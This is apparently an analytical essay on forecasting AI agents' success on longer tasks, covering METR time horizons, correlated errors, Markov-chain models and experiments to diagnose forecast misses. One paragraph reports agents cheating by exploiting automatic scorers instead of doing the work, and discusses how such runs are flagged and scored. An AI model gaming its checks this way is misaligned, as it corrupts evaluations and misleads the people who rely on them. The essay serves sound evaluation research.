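A few tasks can change a measured time horizon considerably. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon without the tasks whose details are public, it fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five research engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how few long tasks there are.

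Task lengths are uncertain. METR finds that about 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true human time, and about 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. The longest recorded lengths are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to be recorded as one of the longest if its length was overestimated. One attempt to correct for this lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

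Accounting for failed human attempts, by contrast, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, according to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked on a task and did not finish it. In the same analysis, the rate at which horizons double changes by less than 10% under every variation tested. The trend over successive models is therefore much more robust than any one model's horizon, but a forecast for one agent requires that agent's horizon.

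Cheating also makes measured horizons uncertain, because a run may pass its automatic check by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work. METR flags suspicious runs using keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. Suppose that in 100 runs on eight-hour tasks an agent succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the tester drops those runs. For a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1, the corresponding 50% horizons are 12 hours, 5 hours 20 minutes and 8 hours. Dropping the runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as on the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

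None of the curve comparisons above tests forecasts on task lengths left out of the fit. METR, and Nguyen and Fithian, withheld some families of tasks, but the remaining families covered nearly the same lengths. Hamilton compared curves fitted to the whole data set. A tester could already fit each curve to tasks under an hour, publish its forecasts for tasks of eight hours or more, and compare them with METR's existing runs. METR's task suite is large enough to reveal a serious error in the half-life curve's forecasts, at least for agents that sometimes succeed on the long tasks.

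According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update adds more open-ended work along with the longer tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A low success rate on such work would be hard to attribute to length, because people judge success on it, whereas the shorter tasks are scored automatically. A fair test of a forecast from short tasks would need to score the long and short tasks the same way.

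## What the direction and shape of a miss reveal

A horizon residual at one task length gives the size and direction of a miss, but many causes could produce it. Residuals at several lengths narrow the list because each cause affects the residual differently as length increases. A slightly wrong hazard gives a residual that doubles when the task length doubles, while a crash that affects one in five runs at submission gives the same residual at every length.

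| Residual as tasks get longer | Candidate causes | Experiment that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and growing (a shortfall) | The fitted error rate was too low; later steps are harder; mistakes or old text cause new mistakes | Place the same work early in some runs and late in others; insert or repair mistakes; reset the history |
| Negative and growing (a surplus) | Tasks differ in error rate; the agent recovers more often later on; a one-time risk in short tasks was counted as a risk per step; long runs have other routes to success | Repeat each short task many times; fit two short lengths instead of one; grade long runs both by stage and by outcome |
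| Near zero, then a sudden drop in success at one length | A limit on steps, tokens or time; a full or summarized context; a new kind of work | Raise one limit at a time and see whether the drop moves; test the new work by itself |
| About the same at every held-out length (a constant offset) | A one-time risk that only the long tasks have; a different success check | Use the same check at every length; search the records for crashes; remove the extra stage |

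### Two opposite misses that can cancel

Suppose an agent never recovers from a mistake and gets each step right 99% of the time on half its tasks and 95% of the time on the other half. It completes 75.2% of 10-step tasks, so a tester who fits the product rule to that rate forecasts 0.752¹⁰, or about 6%, for 100-step tasks. The agent completes 19% of them, because it still finishes 37% of the easier half. The residual is about −1.2.

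An agent might do equally well on every task but become less careful as it works. For example, its chance of a mistake might be 1% at the first step and rise by 0.02 percentage points at each later one, to almost 3% at the hundredth. It would complete 89.6% of 10-step tasks, so the product rule would forecast 33% at 100 steps. It would actually complete 13%, leaving a residual of about +0.9.

A single agent can have both properties. Suppose its error rate starts at 1% on easy tasks and 5% on hard ones, and rises by 0.025 percentage points per step on both. The table gives the forecast from 10-step tasks, the actual success rate and the residual for all three agents.

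| Steps | Easy and hard tasks | Rising error rate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% forecast, 34% actual (−0.35) | 58% forecast, 47% actual (+0.20) | 23% forecast, 25% actual (−0.10) |
| 100 | 5.8% forecast, 18.6% actual (−1.17) | 33.4% forecast, 13.4% actual (+0.92) | 5.1% forecast, 5.3% actual (−0.03) |
| 200 | 0.33% forecast, 6.7% actual (−3.0) | 11.2% forecast, 0.23% actual (+3.9) | 0.26% forecast, 0.04% actual (+1.9) |

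For the agent with both properties, the forecast at 100 steps is almost exactly right, although the product rule is wrong about the agent in two ways. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the model behind it is correct. At 200 steps, the forecast of 0.26% is more than six times too high, but a tester would struggle to notice because rejecting it would take over 1,100 runs without a single success.

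The two simple cases also differ in how the residual changes with task length. With a steadily rising error rate, it roughly quadruples whenever the length doubles. With a mix of easy and hard tasks, it becomes linear once the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, and in this example it then falls by about 1.85 for every further 100 steps. To see either shape, a tester needs at least three held-out lengths, with success rates high enough to measure at each.

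A growing shortfall still doesn't show what caused it, because old text in the context and harder late steps can produce the same success curve.

### Sudden drops and constant offsets

A sudden drop usually points to the test setup. In the tests by Khanal and colleagues, the software stopped a run once the model had read 120,000 tokens or made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. Long tasks are more likely to reach the token limit. Doubling that limit should move the drop to longer tasks if the limit is the cause, but should leave it in place if the cause is a new kind of work, such as the first database migration.

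Outside services can also fail at just one task length. In an early trial by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones. Leaving out the missing runs inflated these models' success rates by up to 15%. Counting those runs as failures would have produced a sudden drop in success on the long tasks, unrelated to the models' ability.

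A constant offset comes from a risk that each long run faces once and the short tasks don't face. If one long run in five crashes while submitting its work, success is 20% lower at every length and the residual is always 0.22. If the short tasks have the same risk, the residual changes with length. Suppose every task, short or long, has a 5% chance of failing at startup and a 0.5% chance of failing at each step. The agent completes 90.4% of 10-step tasks, which gives a forecast of 36% at 100 steps. It completes 58%, because it faces the startup risk once and the forecast counts it ten times. The residual is −0.46 at 100 steps and −0.97 at 200, so the one-time risk appears as a surplus over the forecast that grows with length.

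Fitting to success rates at two short task lengths corrects for startup risk. Dividing the success rate at 20 steps by the rate at 10 cancels that risk and gives the chance of getting through ten more steps.

Crashes can be hard to spot in the scores. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records of 58 failed runs by one multi-agent system. In 26 of them (45%), the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent that directed the others, and the surrounding software had then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. The original labels blamed a different agent in most of these runs. The sample contains only failures, so 45% is not the crash rate across all runs. But if a filter can stop a run at any step, it adds to the chance of failure at each step. A tester who drops crashed runs from the short-task data but keeps them in the long-task data will then see success fall further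 below the prediction as tasks get longer.

### Whether correlated errors make success fall faster

Khanal and colleagues argue in an appendix that success falls faster than the product rule predicts because a confused agent tends to stay confused, which makes its errors positively correlated.

The argument starts from the number of failed steps in a run. Let each of *T* steps fail with probability *e*, and let the covariance between any two failures be *ρe*², with *ρ* above zero. The average number of failures is still *Te*, but the number varies more from run to run. This much is correct. The appendix then concludes that the probability of no failures is at most

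exp(−*eT* − *ρe*²*T*(*T* − 1)/2).

This does not follow from the larger variance, and two steps are enough to show that it is false. The probability that both succeed is exactly

(1 − *e*)² + Cov,

where Cov is the covariance between the two failures, so a positive covariance raises it. If each step fails 10% of the time and the steps are independent, both succeed 81% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, both succeed 90% of the time, but the formula in the appendix allows at most 75%.

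More variance means more runs with many failures, but also more runs with none. In the earlier software engineering example, clustering raised the share of error-free 100-step runs from 0.7% to nearly 5%.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves the general version for systems in which every part must succeed. The true success rate minus the product of the parts' success rates equals a weighted sum of covariances, each between one part's success and the joint success of all the parts after it. When the covariances are positive, the product rule underestimates the true success rate.

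With three or more steps, positive correlation between each pair doesn't guarantee that all of them succeed together more often than they would under independence. Suppose three steps each fail 10% of the time. Each is the only step to fail in 8.9% of runs, and all three fail together in 1.1%. Each pair is positively correlated, yet all three succeed in 72.2% of runs, slightly less than the 72.9% under independence. This exception is contrived and small, and it doesn't justify the appendix's formula.

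Correlated failures do harm when one part of a system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues had two copies of the same model work in sequence, and when either failed, both failed 90% of the time. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association. If each copy fails 39% of the time, a rate from one of their examples, both succeed on about 59% of tasks, compared with 37% if they were independent, and both fail on about 37%, compared with 15%. An agent that reviews its own work will likewise tend to miss the mistakes it was inclined to make, which lowers its recovery rate.

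*Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra, 2025) analyzes how far reliability estimates for machines err, in either direction, when dependent parts are assumed independent. It covers machines that need every part to work and machines that need only one to work.

A mistake can also lower success by raising the rate of later mistakes, but only if the run survives it. In the worked example, the agent has an error rate of 3% per step and recovers from five of every six errors. Suppose the first mistake also doubles the error rate for the rest of the run, even after the agent repairs it. The agent then completes 94.3% of tasks with 10 required steps, which gives a forecast of 56% for tasks with 100, but it completes only 43% of those. The residual is about 0.27. The share of 100-step runs with no mistakes is still 4.8%.

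Khanal and colleagues support their claim with the two shortfalls described earlier, for Qwen3 30B and Mistral Nemo. They forecast success on medium tasks by squaring the short-task success rate, and on long tasks by raising it to the fourth power. Across all ten models, six did worse than forecast on medium tasks, one of them only barely, but eight did better than forecast on long tasks, including Mistral Nemo (8% forecast, 12% observed). The mix of easy and hard tasks at each length would raise long-task success above the forecast in this way, although the human-time bands are too broad for the powers to be exact.

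They also cite early failures as a "direct fingerprint" of correlated errors. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. But the long tasks were more likely harder from the beginning, because an agent still on its first subtask has had little time to accumulate mistakes.

The mistake matters in practice because Khanal and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate. At the same average error rate, spreading errors more evenly across runs leaves fewer runs error-free. Developers would do better to make agents more likely to repair an error and less likely to make another one after it.

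### Evidence that rates depend on the run's history

Repeated runs of the same task give some evidence of how much one bad step raises the chance of another. In Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in everyday and professional software, each of 22 models attempted every task three times. A typical run takes about 20 turns. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyzes the 515 combinations of model and task with at least one success and one failure. Comparing runs within a combination holds the model and the task fixed.

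For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families, and counted a call to any other tool as a deviation. The next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate after a deviating call than after an ordinary one (95% interval 20.2 to 25.2). The base rate of deviation was 18.1%. The estimate comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and allows for some runs deviating more than others. The difference was 24.7 points in runs that failed and 20.7 in runs that succeeded.

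Like the earlier jump from 3.0% to 40.4%, this is strong evidence against independent steps, but it is compatible with the three-state chain because an error state can last several steps. If only the previous call mattered, the 22.7-point effect would shrink to about 5 points after two calls and 1 after three, so it would hardly make the hundredth step riskier than the tenth. To show that the error and recovery rates are not constant, a tester would have to find that mistakes still raise the error rate after the agent has repaired them.

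A deviation is also not necessarily a mistake, since some successful runs take an unusual route that may need several unusual calls in a row. Agents also retried the same failed tool in about 47% of cases, whether or not the run eventually succeeded, and this alone would produce strings of deviating calls. In one of Lee's examples, a failed run matched a successful one for five calls, then switched to a different way of fetching a web page and made 32 more deviating calls. A single switch like this adds dozens of pairs to the data.

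Lee interprets the results as gradual drift. Successful and failed runs used the usual tools to a similar extent up to the halfway point. The difference became clear only near the end, with more than half of the final gap appearing in the last quarter. Part of that gap may result from failure rather than cause it, because a run that has already gone wrong may never reach the usual closing calls, such as writing the output file.

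Tool names also don't reveal when an agent has used the right tool on the wrong file. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the original fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through. The late gap, which Lee treats as evidence against early mistakes, is compatible with this result if agents often make their decisive mistake early but keep calling the usual tools.

Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between runs could cause both the deviations and the failures. Lee proposes an experiment that could settle this but has not run it. It would involve copying runs three-quarters of the way through, letting one copy continue, resetting another to the usual sequence of calls, and prompting a third toward the usual tools. The paper's estimate that restarting suspicious runs would raise their success rate by 8.8 points comes from a statistical model, not from actual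 restarts.

### Experiments that separate the causes

Repeating short tasks can show how much of a miss comes from differences between tasks. By the principle behind Zhao's comparison, an agent with constant rates on each task completes 100 steps as often as it succeeds at ten separate 10-step attempts in a row. The tester can therefore run each 10-step task ten times and count the tasks on which every attempt succeeds.

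| Agent | Product-rule forecast | Tasks with ten successes in ten | Actual success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard tasks | 5.8% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Rising error rate | 33.4% | 33.4% | 13.4% |
| Both | 5.1% | 16.6% | 5.3% |

The repeated runs in the bottom row reveal the two forecast errors that had cancelled out. Differences between tasks make success on long runs about three times as high as the product rule forecasts, and the rising error rate then cuts it by about the same factor.

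For real agents, some tasks are much harder than others. In Lee's data, Claude Opus 4.5 ran each Toolathlon task three times and succeeded in 43.5% of runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded all three times on 8% of tasks and failed all three times on 18%. The actual shares were 31% and 43%.

Repeated runs do not reveal some differences between short attempts and a long run. An agent that chooses a good plan keeps it throughout a long run, but in ten short attempts it has to choose a plan ten times, so the count of perfect scores gives too low a forecast. A server fault shared by all ten attempts makes the forecast too high. The method also relies on the prefix assumption, that long tasks begin like short ones.

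The nested versions of a task that Zhao proposes would test that last assumption. A software repair, for example, could have versions that end after 10, 20 and 40 required steps. If the agent passes the 10-step check less often in the 40-step version than in the 10-step version, something about the longer assignment, such as its instructions, is affecting the agent before much history has built up. If it passes equally often but then fails at a higher rate per step between steps 20 and 40 than between steps 10 and 20, either the history is making the work harder or the later steps are harder in themselves.

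Changing the order of the work can show whether an agent does worse late in a task because the later work is harder or because of what happened earlier in the run. The tester takes one piece of work that doesn't depend on the others and places it first in some runs and last in others. Since the work is the same, a lower success rate when it comes last suggests that the earlier part of the run caused the drop. This test is easy to run with independent repairs but impossible with a migration in which each change builds on the one before. It also doesn't show whether the drop came from earlier mistakes, changed files or the amount of text.

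A tester can measure the effect of a mistake directly by inserting or repairing one. The tester copies a run at some step, plants an error in one copy and lets both continue with the same remaining budget. The difference in later errors is the effect of the planted error. Sinha and colleagues did this with the model's earlier answers in their changed-history experiment, and ChainSWE compared correct files with those the agents had left behind.

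A mistake can survive in the files, in the conversation, or in both, so it helps to repair each separately. If repairing the files restores the success rate, the damaged files were the problem. If deleting the mistake from the conversation restores the success rate while the files stay damaged, the agent was probably imitating or trusting its earlier errors. Peng and colleagues warn that a tester who makes a repair, starts a fresh conversation and reminds the agent of its current goal all at once won't know which one worked.

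Even after a clean repair, an agent may make the same mistake again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, they judged that the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Planted mistakes may be easier to repair than natural ones because they have no underlying reason. An agent usually has some reason for its own mistakes, such as a misread instruction, and that reason remains when the tester corrects the result.

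The last experiment resets or shortens the history while leaving the files unchanged. Peng and colleagues recommend making a new forecast for each version, because a reset can help on short stages too. The earlier agent with four repairs had a forecast of 41%, an observed rate of 10% and a residual of 1.41. If regular resets raise the share of full runs it completes to 30% and its checkpoint rate stays at 80%, the residual falls to 0.31, which means most of the shortfall depended on history. If the resets also raise the checkpoint rate to 90%, the forecast becomes 66% and the residual is 0.78, so part of the gain came from doing every stage better.

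Comparing runs that happened to have their history summarized with runs that didn't cannot replace this experiment. Peng and colleagues cite SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long software projects, in which none of the 71 runs with a summarized history passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. At that rate about six of the 71 would have passed, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But software usually summarizes a history when it gets too long, and many of those runs may have been long because they were already failing.

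Changing the history can also hurt performance. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad whose contents appeared in the prompt at every turn. On long tasks, the notepad hurt six of the ten models and didn't clearly help any, probably because writing notes used up steps and the notes filled the context. A reset can also remove information the agent needs, so the old history may have been harmful even if the agent does no better after the reset.

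A tester can separate the effect of a history's content from the effect of its length by replacing the old text with different text of the same length. Peng and colleagues describe such an experiment with language models playing repeated games in which each player can cooperate or act selfishly. Replacing the record of past play with an invented record of cooperation, while keeping the prompt the same length, largely restored cooperation. The same swap would be harder in a software task because the invented history would also have to agree with the files the agent finds.

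## Changing the model after a miss and testing it again

Once experiments have shown what a forecast left out, the tester can add it to the chain and forecast again. The three-state chain gives the chance of finishing *n* required steps as *g*ⁿ. If *ρ* is the share of errors from which the agent eventually recovers, then

*g* = (1 − *q*) / (1 − *qρ*).

In the worked example, *ρ* is *r*/(*r* + *b*), or 83%.

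### Four extensions

| Extension | Formula | Added parameters | Miss it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks: rates vary between tasks | Success = *w g*₁ⁿ + (1 − *w*) *g*₂ⁿ | Two: the share *w* of easy tasks and a second rate | A surplus that grows with length |
| Piling errors: uncorrected errors cause more errors | Error rate with *k* uncorrected errors = *q* + *ck* | One: *c* | A shortfall against rates measured in nearly clean runs |
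| Hard errors: a second error state is harder to leave | *ρ* = (1 − *h*) *r*/(*r* + *b*) + *h r*₂/(*r*₂ + *b*) | Two: the share *h* of hard errors and their recovery rate *r*₂ | A shortfall when short runs contain mostly easy recoveries |
| Fading recovery: old errors are harder to repair | Recovery rate in the *a*th step of an error = *rφ*ᵃ⁻¹ | One: *φ*, below 1 | The same shortfall |

Of the four extensions, only mixed tasks make the logarithm of success follow a curve instead of a straight line as tasks get longer. The other three change only *ρ*, because a run that has repaired all its errors starts the next required step afresh. With them, the line stays straight but falls more steeply.

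In the extension that lets errors pile up, each uncorrected error raises the error rate. If each one adds 10 percentage points to the worked example's rate and the agent repairs errors one at a time, *ρ* drops from 83% to 71%, and success on 100 required steps drops from 60% to 41%. Success on 10 steps is 91.5%, and raising that to the tenth power also gives 41%. The extension therefore corrects a forecast built from step-level rates, but it can't explain why a product rule fitted to success on short tasks fails on long ones. To explain that, *k* must also count repaired errors that remain in the conversation, as with the earlier agent whose first mistake doubled its error rate for the rest of the run.

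The parameter *c* is also hard to measure. In 200 ten-step runs, this agent would make a second error about 14 times and a third about 5 times, which is too few to tell whether each further error does as much harm as the one before.

Hard errors cause a miss because they build up slowly. Suppose five of every six errors are easy, with a 45% chance of recovery per step, and the sixth is hard, with a 5% chance. Ten-step records contain too few steps spent in hard errors, so their average recovery rate, 33%, is too high for longer tasks. A chain with a single error state and this recovery rate forecasts 66% success on tasks with 100 required steps and 13% on tasks with 500, when the true rates are 60% and 8%.

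It can be hard to tell whether an agent gets worse at recovering after a failed attempt or has hit an error that was hard from the start. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Either the failure made later attempts worse, or edits that fail once tend to be difficult.

The repair figures from *SkillHorizon*'s smallest workloads fit both explanations exactly. Agents there repaired 84.4% of failed goals within three checks and 87.9% within seven. Those figures would result if agents never repaired 12% of failed goals and had a 66% chance of repairing each of the others at every check. They would also result if the chance of repair started at 68% for every goal and shrank by 44% from one check to the next. Both versions imply that agents eventually repair about 88%, so the choice between them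 matters little for forecasting, but it matters to a developer who wants to fix the agent. The developer could test them by copying a run at the moment of an error and continuing it many times. A constant recovery rate from check to check would suggest that the error was simply hard to repair, while a falling rate would suggest that the agent becomes less likely to repair an error the longer it persists.

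*Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests similar models as next steps when a simple chain doesn't fit the runs. A *semi-Markov* model lets the chance of leaving a state depend on the time already spent there, so it can represent recovery that becomes less likely the longer an agent stays in an error state. A *hidden Markov* model allows states that the records don't show directly, such as a deep mistake that looks like a slip. A mixture of chains can represent a mix of different kinds of tasks.

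### Refitting the mixed tasks

The earlier agent that never recovers, and gets each step right 99% of the time on half its tasks and 95% on the other half, makes a good test case. The product rule forecast 6% success for it at 100 steps, and it achieved 19%. Suppose the tester now runs each of 200 ten-step tasks five times. These are the average counts, rounded to whole tasks:

| Successes in five runs | Tasks in the records | Tasks expected if all had the same rate |
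|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 48 |
| 4 | 58 | 79 |
| 3 | 41 | 53 |
| 2 | 24 | 17 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three averages are enough to fit two groups. Let *m*₁ be the share of runs that succeed, *m*₂ the share of pairs of runs of the same task that both succeed, and *m*₃ the share of triples that all succeed. Here they are 0.751, 0.5875 and 0.4765. The two groups' success rates at 10 steps are the solutions of *x*² − *ux* + *v* = 0, where

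*u* = (*m*₃ − *m*₁*m*₂) / (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) and *v* = *um*₁ − *m*₂.

The solutions are 0.904 and 0.598, and the average is right only if each group contains half the tasks. Their tenth roots are the per-step rates, 99.0% and 95.0%. The new forecast for 100 steps is 0.5 × 0.904¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.598¹⁰, or 18.6%. It matches the true rate this closely only because the table contains average counts.

If all tasks had the same rate and the runs were independent, *m*₂ would be 0.751², or 0.564. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that a hidden condition shared by repeated runs can raise *m*₂ above that value but not lower it, and recommends investigating a large gap before treating the runs as independent. The hidden condition could be task difficulty or something else, such as a shared server fault.

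The tester also has to keep every task. Zhao simulated METR's data without the tasks that all or none of the other models solved. Leaving them out raised the estimated shift between the one-run and two-run success curves by 0.15 to 0.32, compared with errors of about 0.02 or less with every task included. A shift that is too large makes a rising hazard look constant or falling, so a tester who drops such tasks as uninformative could pick the wrong extension.

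### How many tasks and runs this takes

The table shows roughly how many ten-step tasks are needed to reject a single rate for this agent four times out of five, at the 5% significance level.

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 415 | 830 |
| 3 | 150 | 450 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 |

Running each task more times reduces the total number of runs needed, but 15 tasks may not represent the work the agent will do. Two runs per task can show that tasks differ, but they give only *m*₁ and *m*₂, which aren't enough to fit the two groups. The same two averages could come from 80% of tasks having a success rate of 83% and the rest 44%, which gives 12% success at 100 steps, or from 30% of tasks at 98.5% and the rest at 65%, which gives 27%. Three runs per task are enough to determine the groups, and a fourth is needed to check whether two groups fit the data.

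Detecting the groups is also much easier than forecasting from them. With 50 tasks run five times each, the repaired forecast of 18.6% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 1,100 tasks, or 55,000 steps. Measuring this agent's success rate directly at 100 steps would take fewer steps for the same precision, since 380 tasks run once each use 38,000.

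### A test length can be used only once

The tester added task groups to the model because the agent did better than forecast at 100 steps. Because that result helped choose the extended model, matching it is no longer evidence for the extension. An extension with a free parameter can often match one success rate exactly, whether or not it describes the agent.

Three different repairs to the model show the problem, because all of them match the agent's success rates of 75% at 10 steps and 19% at 100. The first is the pair of task groups. The second lets difficulty vary smoothly across tasks by multiplying the average hazard by a random factor for each task, with a mean of 1. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) uses such a factor for the time agents take to finish a task. If the factor follows a gamma distribution with variance *z*, and the average hazard is *λ*, success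 at *n* steps is 1/(1 + *zλn*)^(1/*z*). The third repair treats all tasks as alike but gives every run a 12% risk of failing at startup, plus a 1.5% risk at each step.

| Repair | 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two task groups | 6.7% | 0.33% |
| Smooth spread of difficulty | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| Startup risk | 3.9% | 0.04% |

The next test should use a new task length, above 100 steps, and the tester should publish all three forecasts before running it. Distinguishing the two-group forecast from the smooth-spread forecast would take about 1,000 tasks at 200 steps, but fewer than 200 tasks at 500 steps. At very long lengths, the forecasts would be hard to distinguish because almost no runs would succeed under any of them.

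The extrapolation ratio also changes. The longest length used in fitting is now 100 steps, so a forecast for 500 has a ratio of 5, although most data still come from ten-step runs. If the revised forecast misses at 500 and the tester changes the model again, 500 also becomes fitting data. A tester who can test only a few long lengths should therefore keep the longest one unused until the model is final. A rolling test likewise adds each length to the fitting data before forecasting the next.

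### Why a better fit can forecast worse

Adding a parameter never makes the best fit worse, but it can make a forecast much less precise. Suppose the tester measures the worked example's agent with 1,000 runs at 5 required steps and 1,000 at 10. A model with one constant rate forecasts success at 100 steps with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%, around the true 60%. If the model also lets the rate rise or fall steadily with length, the interval runs from under 1% to 100%. The extra parameter is estimated from a tiny difference between the results at 5 and 10 steps, and extrapolating to 100 steps greatly magnifies any error in it.

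The AIC penalty for extra parameters gives limited protection. In this example, the constant rate is correct, but AIC would select the bent curve about 16% of the time. Whenever it did, the forecast for 100 steps would be either at least 25 times too low or above 100%, which is impossible. The penalty is also the same whether the tester wants to forecast 12 steps or 1,000.

*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) found this reversal in toy systems that discover equations. A growth curve that levels off had a better AIC than a simpler power law when both were fitted to 500 rounds. But when the researchers fitted both to the first 100 rounds and forecast the other 400, the power law was more accurate in all five cases. In one case, the extra parameter for leveling off was negative, a sign that it was fitting noise. The test has the same form as a forecast from short tasks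 to long ones, though these systems aren't agents working on tasks.

Evidence from agents is less direct. Nguyen and Fithian found that one slope shared by all 26 AI models predicted results on withheld tasks better than METR's separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures. A single flexible curve estimated from all the models' data beat the shared slope, but the separate flexible curves METR had tried for each model did not. These comparisons did not test longer tasks, however.

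The ranking of curves can change even when they are tested on lengths within the measured range. When Hou and colleagues scored their bending curves on lengths left out of the fit instead of on the fitted data, a different curve came out best for 6 of the 19 combinations of model and task.

A tester should therefore add one extension at a time, and only when an experiment supports it. Where possible, the tester should measure the new parameter separately rather than infer it from the bend in a success curve. For example, the tester could use repeated runs for mixed tasks, or planted errors for errors that pile up.

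### What to report, and when to decline

Readers need enough detail to see what a forecast depends on. The table shows a report for the earlier data set of 200 ten-step runs.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Length forecast and extrapolation ratio | 100 steps from runs of 10, a ratio of 10 |
| Success criterion | No fatal failure by step 100 |
| Events behind each rate | 56 errors, 32 recoveries, 6 fatal failures |
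| Forecast with 95% interval | 65% (41% to 82%) |
| Rival forecasts | 5% with no recovery; 74% with a constant hazard from the start |
| Models tried and lengths already used to choose between them | Three-state chain only; none |

The 74% comes from applying the constant-hazard model in Ord's half-life essay to the six fatal failures in 200 runs. It lies inside the chain's interval, so a result near 70% would support both models. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* would also have the tester report how they turned records into states, how many states they used, and the results of both checks of fit. If either check fails, the paper recommends withholding conclusions until the tester has split the data, redefined the states or used a richer model.

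Too few failures are another reason to decline to make a prediction. In Mittal's test, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on every run at 2 and 4 links. Assuming 15 runs at each length and a constant error rate, we would estimate with 95% confidence that its success rate at 16 links was at least 59%. The observed rate was 13%. The estimate was wrong because the error rate rose, which the tester could not have known from records with no failures.

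The tester should also decline to make a prediction if the long task includes work that the short ones lack, or will reach a context or time limit that no short run came near. Neither more short runs nor a more detailed chain can provide the error and recovery rates for these conditions.

Sometimes the data support several models whose forecasts are too far apart to be useful for some decisions. The three revised models above predict success rates from 0.04% to 2.7% at 500 steps. A bank that needs an agent to succeed at least half the time can reject this one under all three. An evaluator who has to show that the agent completes a dangerous task less than once in 1,000 attempts can't rely on them, because only the startup-risk model predicts a rate below that limit.

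Forecasters can also decline to use particular estimates. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects when agents will reach time horizons of a workweek or a work year. It follows METR's fitting rule and omits every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, which keeps unreliable measurements out of the fit. The projection still extends to 2,000 hours, 125 times the longest horizon allowed in the fit, and the paper describes its dates as an extrapolation of the trend.
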